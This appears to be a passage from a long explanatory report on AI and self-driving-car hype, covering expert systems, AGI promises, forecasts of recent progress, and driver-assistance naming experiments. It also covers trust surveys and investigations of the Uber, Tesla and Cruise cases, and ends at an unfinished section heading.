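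Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began in the same period as bold and disputed ideas, and university researchers founded companies to sell both. The database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. A technology promoted with a bold vision can succeed if customers can afford to use the product. Hype helps to explain why so many companies bought expert systems before they knew the running costs, and they stopped buying them because of those costs.

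In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned of a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, Japan gave up, the start-ups failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He thought it unlikely, but much of it had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA moved its attention to high-performance numerical computing, and federal budget cuts unrelated to AI also contributed to the decline in AI funding.

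Galanos objects to the idea of AI winters because AI is a bundle of technologies that people kept developing under other names. Someone who took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s and then worked as a research assistant never noticed a winter. The US Commerce Department estimated the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1993, and in South Korea, funding for AI rose steadily through the supposed winter. Haigh, however, points out that by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak, and that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Relabelling explains some of the fall in mentions, but not the fall in money for expert systems.

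The boom is awkward evidence for step 4, because the methods behind today's AI came mainly from work that the boom had neglected. Neural networks had their own wave of excitement around 1960, but by the 1980s the main AI textbooks barely covered them. One from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. A few researchers kept working on them, often under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". The boom may have displaced this work on a large scale, since the money and students went to expert systems. But neural networks also needed far more computing power and data than anybody had in 1985, so more money then might not have helped much. DARPA also funded some work that proved useful later, on speech recognition and on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon.

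Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that busts affect research funding as well as commercial investment. Researchers who made no promises themselves can therefore lose their grants when someone else's product fails.

### Why researchers take part

Many researchers exaggerate even though they know this history. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many worried that hype would harm their work but admitted to making slightly exaggerated promises to secure funds.

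One interviewee described a psychologist who wanted to use a desktop robot with autistic children. Colleagues advised against promising speech recognition, because it did not work on children's voices at the time and the project was not about speech. The social scientists who decided which proposals could go forward would not let the project through without that promise. Another interviewee, who applied machine learning to construction, said that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it did not use the term AI.

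The studies of promotional words in grant applications did not show why bolder proposals won more often. These interviews suggest that reviewers sometimes ask for exaggeration, but the sample of 25 people, many of them at one research centre, is too limited to show how common this is. When reviewers do ask for it, honest applicants lose funding, and the exaggerated proposals add to expectations that the whole field may later have to meet.

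*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) attributes exaggeration not only to outright deception but also to innocent causes, such as badly constructed data sets and failures in testing. A researcher may sincerely believe a result that a better test would have overturned. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) focuses more on the direction of the field and builds on earlier criticism that researchers chase record scores and all adopt similar approaches.

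### Artificial general intelligence as a promise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can perform any intellectual task a person can. Critics argue that talk of AGI serves the people who would profit from it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument.

Ordinary hype is short-lived because people can soon see whether the product works. Deep hype promises a transformation of civilisation at some vague future date, so it is almost impossible to check now. Nobody agrees on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, when it will come or what it will be worth. On this account, the vagueness is useful because different investors can read their own hopes into the promise, and a company can revise it without admitting failure. Venture capitalists gain because they make money from companies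 that might grow enormously. The promise also affects policy, because if people believe AGI is inevitable and will decide humanity's future, regulation can look like a dangerous delay, and the companies building AGI can present themselves as the right ones to manage it.

The account fits some of the theory well. A promise of AGI provides legitimacy, in van Lente's sense, and is too general to become a requirement unless somebody insists. But the account comes from a theoretical paper based on public statements, so it cannot establish how much investors would have spent without them. A self-interested promise can also be true. Many AI companies' claims are also more specific than the account implies, with dates that have already passed.

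Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion worldwide in 2024, but this includes mergers and acquisitions and so has the same weakness as the $80 billion figure for self-driving cars. Companies' own accounts are a better guide to new spending. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on property and equipment in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres, up from about $53 billion the year before. The $1 billion budget of Strategic Computing, even if tripled to allow for inflation, equals only 12 days of Alphabet's spending in 2025. Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and serve paying cloud customers, so hope of AGI can explain only part of this spending.

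### Forecasts and results since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) all expected progress to be slower than it was.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
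| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
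| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Simon and Newell's second prediction has now also come true, more than half a century late.

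This is strong evidence against the view that present AI is mostly hype, but weaker evidence that nobody hyped it, because most of these forecasters had nothing to sell. The leaders of AI companies did, and Todd finds that they were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, gives a less flattering count. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed. They included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the site picks the most prominent ones. It also gives a forecast that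 is six months late the same grade as one that never comes true. The two sources are compatible, because company leaders often missed their dates even though the technology advanced faster than most other people expected.

### Capability, revenue and effects on the economy

The claim that AI is overhyped can refer to what the systems can do, what customers pay for them, or how much they change the economy, and whether it is true depends on which is meant.

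Most forecasters underestimated AI's capability, at least on tasks with checkable answers. They also underestimated revenue, which by Funk's standard is better evidence than a benchmark because it shows that customers want the product. Revenue is not profit, however, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Large effects on output and employment have not appeared yet. Todd and most other forecasters expected this, but those who had promised a rapid transformation of work were wrong. The oldest miss on the Ledger's list is one such promise, Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

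Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain why AI's economic effects can lag behind its capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took longer than a year or two to transform society after they became good enough.

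Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, test scores will overstate how much of an ordinary job AI can do, because few jobs consist mainly of tasks that a computer can check. Kapoor and colleagues have just founded an organisation to study such bottlenecks, so they have some stake in finding them important, but the lack of large economic effects so far is consistent with their view.

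It is also consistent with a delay, since capable agents are recent and companies may need a few more years to reorganise around them. Some AI company leaders predict a century of progress in a few years, but it is too early to judge that prediction. A useful early test would be whether a field like drug development speeds up, where AI can already help with discovery but trials still take as long as before.

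## Experiments and surveys on product claims, driver behaviour and public trust

The case for useful hype fails at step 5 if the harm from exaggeration outweighs the benefits of the engineering. With cars, the most direct harm would come from a driver who believes an inflated claim and stops watching the road. Researchers have tested parts of this possibility by describing the same system to people in different ways, and by asking drivers what they think their own cars can do.

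### One system under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020) report the most informative experiment in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by American motor clubs, funded it.

The researchers recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car that could steer and control its speed at the same time. All of them drove the same Cadillac, with its logos covered. Its driver assistance system, Super Cruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, and a camera checks that they are looking ahead. Half the participants knew the system as DriveAssist and the other half as AutonoDrive.

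Both groups got the same safety information, but the DriveAssist material emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive material emphasised what the system could do and the work it would save. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with both hands behind the head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly and flatly. Some participants read the booklet, others watched the video, and the rest went for a demonstration drive. Each participant then filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles of motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and answered many of the same questions again.

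All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to keep watching the road. But the AutonoDrive group expected much more of the car. The first questionnaire described eight possible collisions, such as one with a deer walking towards the lane, and in all eight cases this group was more confident that the car would avoid a crash by itself. It was also more confident in seven of 18 other driving situations. Chance alone would produce one or two differences among 26 questions, so it is unlikely to explain all 15.

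| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Knew, after driving, that the system does not respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to take back the wheel | 6% | 23% |
| Thought the name made the system sound too capable | 11% | 42% |

Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so the first two rows measure confidence rather than misuse. The fourth row relates more directly to safety. Partway through the drive, the system stopped steering without warning, and the researchers timed how long people took to grasp the wheel. The difference looks large but could be due to chance, because few people were slow. The researchers also often told people to take the wheel, so some participants may have been waiting for that instruction.

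Driving the car did not correct the false beliefs. After the drive, the groups differed on only three of the eight collision questions, solely because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. The share of that group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight bend rose from 27 to 62 percent. The motorway was quiet, so people had a pleasant drive and saw nothing to contradict their guesses.

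AAA (2020), the federation of motor clubs, publicised the study by telling consumers not to "buy the hype", and said that motorists tend to overlook safety limitations when branding suggests automated driving. That claim goes slightly further than the results, because participants were wrong about what the car would do but nearly all of them knew what they had to do themselves. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024) is a journal article on the same question, but the teams overlap, so it is not an independent confirmation.

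### What a name suggests by itself

Singer and Jenness changed the name, the pictures and the tone together, so they could not isolate the effect of the name. Teoh (2020) tested names alone in *What's in a name?*. Teoh works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund.

In a 2018 telephone survey, interviewers asked 2,005 American drivers what they thought would be safe to do while using a driver assistance system. The survey used five system names: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW), ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). According to The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019), the interviewers gave only these names, without the brands or any other information about the systems.

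Of the drivers asked about Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3 percent for the others. The names were also a poor guide to what the products could do, because Super Cruise was the system that allowed hands-free driving, while Autopilot required drivers to keep touching the wheel.

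One weakness of the survey is that it partly measures the product's reputation. Autopilot was already famous in 2018, and some people must have recognised it as Tesla's and answered from what they had seen in the news. *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* (Nees, 2018) tested a wider set of 13 terms. Drivers rated each from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is). Several terms implied a different division of work from their technical definitions, so the problem isn't confined to one company's brand.

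### People who use driver assistance regularly

Regular use may not correct drivers' first impressions of partial automation. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things, such as eating or texting, with the system on than when driving unassisted.

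The best-known result comes from IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), which reports how many users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The share was 53 percent for Super Cruise, 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for ProPILOT Assist. The survey measured whether people felt comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road, not whether they actually did so.

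Super Cruise came first, although its name gives little indication of who is driving. If names were the main cause, Autopilot should have come first. The system's design is a plausible explanation, because a driver whose hands are free has less to do. The owners also differed. Torque News reports that most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were evenly split, and that most Super Cruise owners were over 50. People who want a car that drives itself may also choose the brand that seems closest to offering one.

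The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) cites several studies, including one from 2025, in which drivers frequently switched driver assistance off or stopped using it. Some owners may instead trust these systems too little, or find them annoying.

### Autonowashing and the objections to it

The researcher Liza Dixon introduced the term autonowashing in 2020. She modelled it on greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. She was concerned about claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a system needs.

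When a German court objected to Tesla's advertising that year, Elon Musk replied that the company had taken the word "Autopilot" from aviation. The comparison is accurate for people who know that aircraft autopilots need a crew to supervise them, but Teoh's results suggest that many drivers don't know this.

A more serious objection is that the word blames marketing too much. Super Cruise users were the most willing to stop watching the road, although the name suggests less automation than "Autopilot" does. Drivers' attention could wander because the car steers well, whatever the system is called. In that case, a better driver-monitoring camera might do more good than a more modest name.

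But the AutonoDrive material supports Dixon on one point. It contained no false statement, yet it left most people in that group wrong about whether the car would respond to a vehicle alongside. A rule against false claims would not have prohibited this material. Asking buyers whether they felt misled would not have revealed the problem either, because many people in the group thought the name overstated the system's abilities, yet the group as a whole still overestimated them.

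### From overconfidence to crashes

None of these studies can show how many crashes inflated claims cause. Serious errors are too rare to observe reliably in an experiment of this size. The 90 participants drove about 2,800 miles in total. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the expected number of injury crashes in the whole experiment is about 0.01, and a researcher sat in the passenger seat to reduce the risk further.

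Simulators let researchers study crashes without putting anyone in danger. Singer and Jenness describe a German study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, in which people read material meant to raise or lower their trust in a more advanced system, which drives itself but may need the driver to take over. The high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road, reacted more slowly when they had to take back control in an emergency, and were more likely to crash. This is the best evidence that a description can affect safety. But people in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, and the researchers staged the emergency.

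To estimate deaths from such a result, we would need to know how often real systems fail, how many drivers are looking away when they do, and how many of them would have been attentive with more modest marketing. We would also have to subtract any deaths the same systems prevent. A driver who buys driver assistance because of an exaggerated advertisement but uses it properly could be safer as a result.

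### Public trust in driverless cars

People who don't own these systems tend to have the opposite attitude. For years, AAA has asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The early figures here come from Fortune (2017) and Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), and the later ones from Teslarati and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

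| Survey | Afraid to ride | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | Fortune |
| Late 2017 | 63% | Insurance Journal |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Insurance Journal |
| 2021 | 54% | Teslarati |
| 2022 | 55% | Teslarati |
| 2023 | 68% | Teslarati |
| 2024 | 66% | Teslarati |
| 2025 | About 60% | Puma |

AAA changed its survey method in 2020, so earlier results are not directly comparable with later ones, according to *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020). The apparent big improvement between 2018 and 2021 may therefore reflect the new method. Fear rose sharply once before the change and once after it. The first rise came after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The second, from 55 to 68 percent, appeared in a January 2023 survey. The San Francisco crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian can't have caused that rise, because it happened nine months later.

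The share of respondents who would trust a self-driving car was 15 percent in 2022, 9 percent in 2024 and 13 percent in 2025. Kelley Blue Book gives the 2025 sample as 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The 13-point jump in fear is far too large to be due to sampling error, but the 4-point rise in trust from 2024 to 2025 might be.

The AAA Foundation surveys about 2,000 people a year and asks about driver assistance and driverless cars separately. Between 2019 and 2025, trust in driver assistance rose while trust in driverless systems fell. People also became less comfortable with the idea of fully driverless taxis but more comfortable with driverless trains, so they had not turned against automation in general. Of the 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period, about 35 percent came to prefer a lower level of automation and 23 percent a higher one.

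In 2026 most people are still wary of driverless cars. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 71 percent would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43 percent who would be "not at all comfortable". YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy. Their main fear was job losses, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, and a good safety record would not address that fear. But Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, describes growing openness, and YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that more Americans would consider using Waymo even as their general impression of it got worse.

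### Whether a ride changes people's minds

In the Pew survey, 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. This could mean that riding reassures people, or that confident people are more likely to try it. If riding changed nobody's mind, people who were extremely or very comfortable would have to be about nine times as likely as everyone else to have taken a ride. That difference is large but possible, since riding is voluntary.

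People who live near a driverless taxi service do not necessarily use it. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed doubted the cars' safety and only 5 percent had recently used a driverless taxi. The same share of people nationally have ever ridden in a driverless car.

Singer and Jenness asked the same people before and after a drive, which rules out this kind of self-selection. Both groups found driver assistance less frightening afterwards, so a ride in a driverless car probably reassures people too. But a single ride gives almost no evidence of how safe the car is. At the human rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of such a crash on an average Waymo trip of 4.25 miles is about 1 in 62,000. A car ten times as dangerous would nearly always give an equally smooth ride. Waymo's safety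 record may well justify its passengers' trust, but a pleasant trip would also reassure the passengers of a company with a worse record.

### How the same publicity can produce too much trust and too little

Owners who stop watching the road and people who won't get into a robotaxi are mostly different groups judging different machines. The owners chose to buy driver assistance and use it every week without a crash. Most of the public has never been in a driverless car and knows such cars from advertisements and the news.

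Both attitudes can show up in one survey. *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet) reports that in 2023, when the share of Americans afraid of self-driving cars jumped to 68 percent, 22 percent expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive without supervision. Publicity had also convinced more people that the cars were coming than that they were safe. In AAA's 2019 survey, reported by Insurance Journal (2019), 55 percent thought that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, but only 19 percent would be comfortable putting their family in one.

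Crashes can turn excessive trust into distrust. Publicity leads some owners to rely too much on driver assistance, and a few of them crash. Journalists report that a "self-driving" car has crashed, and readers who can't tell driver assistance from a driverless car become more afraid of both. AAA's Greg Brannon gave roughly this explanation for the recent fear, pointing to high-profile crashes in which drivers had relied too much on existing technology. The explanation fits the timing of the 2023 rise in fear, but AAA did not test it. If it is right, a company that oversells driver assistance harms companies that have built something better.

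Overstated claims can also lead to disappointment, as Beggiato and Krems found in an experiment. They gave 51 people an accurate, an overstated or an understated description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The participants then used it on three simulator trips over six weeks. Those given the overstated description began with as much trust as those given the accurate one, but lost some with each drive and ended with the least. In the other two groups trust generally grew. This seems to contradict the AutonoDrive result, where participants kept their inflated beliefs after the drive, but Singer and Jenness point out that their participants seldom met a situation that would have exposed the system's limits. Hype may therefore last a long time when a system rarely fails, which is also when it is most dangerous.

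The difference matters for efforts to build public trust. Suppose a system deserves a trust score of 5 out of 10, but the 10% of people who own it give it 8 and everyone else gives it 3. The average is 3.5, so people seem to need reassurance. A campaign that raised every score by 1.5 would bring the average to 5, but it would also raise the owners' score to 9.5, when they already trusted the system too much.

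### Exaggerated science news and trust in scientists

Researchers in any field who promise too much may also damage trust in science. Many people assert that they do, but in 2013 the ethicists Zubin Master and David Resnik pointed out that there was very little evidence for this, and the evidence since then is mixed.

Exaggeration often starts with the scientists' own institutions. A team led by Petroc Sumner at Cardiff University compared 462 British university press releases on health with the papers behind them. About a third claimed a cause where the paper had found only a correlation, or made a similar overstatement. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81 percent of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. But exaggerated press releases were no more likely to get news coverage, which casts doubt on step 1 of the case for useful hype.

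The Cardiff researchers then ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases. They changed the claims in some to match the evidence, added an explicit warning about cause and effect to others, and did both to a third group. They found no sign that the more careful versions got less coverage. At least with health news, institutions that exaggerate to get attention may be taking a risk without gaining coverage.

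The effects on trust are smaller and less consistent. In a 2008 experiment by the communication researcher Jakob Jensen, students read news stories about cancer research and found the scientists more trustworthy when the scientists admitted the limits of their own work. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Telling people that a figure was uncertain reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and giving the uncertainty as a numerical range had hardly any effect.

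These experiments tested caution within a single article. The fear about hype is that people lose faith after years of broken promises, which a ten-minute experiment can't reproduce. Long-running opinion surveys give some indication of whether this happens. In the US General Social Survey, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community stayed at around 40 percent from the 1970s to 2018. Over much of that time, promotional words in the NIH's grant abstracts roughly doubled. Confidence doesn't appear to have collapsed in those four decades, but it might have risen without the hype, and few voters read grant abstracts.

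## Crash investigations, court cases and regulators' findings

Official investigators, unlike experimenters, have examined real deaths, often using data the car recorded every fraction of a second. Hype could contribute to such deaths in three ways: a company's claims may mislead users, its public deadlines may hurry developers, or the company may hide what went wrong to protect its reputation. The records on Tesla mostly concern misled users, those on Uber concern hurried developers, and those on Cruise concern withheld information.

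### How Uber's test car failed in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign legal blame.

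The car's sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, far enough for the car to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
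| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings.

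Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, in case of a false alarm. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. The wait probably affected the outcome. By the NTSB's figures, the car was travelling at 43 mph when it detected the emergency, roughly 73 feet from Herzberg, and full braking would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the 39 mph at which it did.

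Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber had solved both problems by December 2018. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's path and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result.

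Only the operator was left to prevent the crash. She was alone in the car, with a television show streaming on her phone, and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber seldom checked the videos from its in-car cameras and had no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and the operator had driven the same loop 73 times without a crash.

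Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Its safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Advertising is unlikely to have misled her, since Uber had trained her for three weeks and taught her the system's limits.

### Whether a demonstration hurried Uber's engineers

The NTSB did not mention a deadline in its findings. The closest its members came was vice chairman Bruce Landsberg's separate statement that significant risk remained "despite widespread marketing enthusiasm". He was commenting on the industry and did not say that enthusiasm had caused this crash.

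The evidence of pressure comes from journalists. Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, summarises a New York Times report that staff were anxious about a ride planned for April 2018, with which they hoped to impress the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Uber had also planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018).

Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees and read internal documents. Managers feared that Khosrowshahi would close the self-driving unit, which was behind its rivals. In November 2017 a product document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres.

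The timing is suggestive, but the engineers wrote in their email that sudden braking or swerving is dangerous if the hazard isn't real and the drivers behind are not paying attention. Uber gave investigators a similar reason, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. The change would both make the ride smoother and reduce false alarms, so it doesn't show which was the motive. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, by a former adviser to Google's car project, adds that every self-driving car has to ignore some doubtful objects, and that developers can always get a smoother ride by braking for fewer of them.

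Business Insider's wording also varied. Its full investigation says the decision "may have been motivated" partly by a wish to please the boss, but Matousek and Bort omit the "may" in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*.

The decision to use one operator per car is better evidence of hurry. Uber told NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars, and employees told Business Insider that it let the unit log more miles. At the time, the industry treated miles as a measure of progress, and Uber later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". But the product document can't explain the change, because Uber made it earlier, in September and October 2017.

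A leaked email also warned managers about frequent accidents, according to Sherman (2018) in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (the crash was in March, not April). After Business Insider published its investigation, Khosrowshahi told employees several times that "we have screwed up", according to its article *'We have screwed up'*. Uber also said that only a few people had received bonuses for reaching milestones, and that it had ended these bonuses.

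Uber's wish to show progress probably contributed to the crash, mainly by encouraging the company to spread its operators thinly. But most of the documented pressure came from inside the company. Uber announced its deal for up to 24,000 Volvos in the same month as the product document, and there is little sign that this public promise affected either decision.

### Tesla's drivers and the Autopilot investigation

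Tesla sells driver assistance to the public, so its claims reach the people who have to supervise the car. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, first investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. It closed the case without identifying a defect trend. Anand reports in *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation* that the agency also treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the investigation's scope.

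A second investigation, which ended in April 2024, covered 956 crashes. Investigators set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have seen in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes for which investigators could measure this.

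NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is the strongest official support for the idea that drivers misunderstand driver assistance, but the gap has two possible causes.

According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead drivers to trust the system too much, whereas other manufacturers use words like "assist". The design also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, because Autopilot resisted their attempts to adjust the steering and switched off its own steering if they persisted. It also did little to check that they were paying attention. NHTSA did not estimate the separate effects of the name and the design.

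In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot to add stronger warnings through a software update, but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of them by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, and that inquiry still appears to be open. In October 2025 the agency also began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.88 million cars, after reports that some had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

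### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

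Tesla replied that McGee had accepted responsibility and had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. It said that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the verdict would set back the development of life-saving technology.

The verdict only loosely supports the explanation that users were misled. The jury accepted claims about both the design and the warnings, so the 33 percent of the blame it assigned to the carmaker is not an estimate of how much the marketing contributed. McGee also testified about his expectations after a crash for which he was mostly to blame, so he had a reason to emphasise the car's failings.

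Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed that month. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

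### California's case over the names

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising, mainly through the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla answered that it had always told drivers to supervise the car, and that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting.

In late 2025 an administrative judge ruled for the DMV and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the findings but gave Tesla time to comply. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and in February 2026 the DMV said the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid a suspension. Tesla has since asked a court to overturn the finding that it advertised falsely.

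Tesla also said that no customer had complained, but the AutonoDrive experiment suggests that complaints are a poor guide to whether a name misleads people. The DMV didn't have to prove that the names had caused a crash, and didn't try to. We can therefore learn a lot from the case about whether the names were misleading, but very little about how much harm they did.

### What Cruise told regulators

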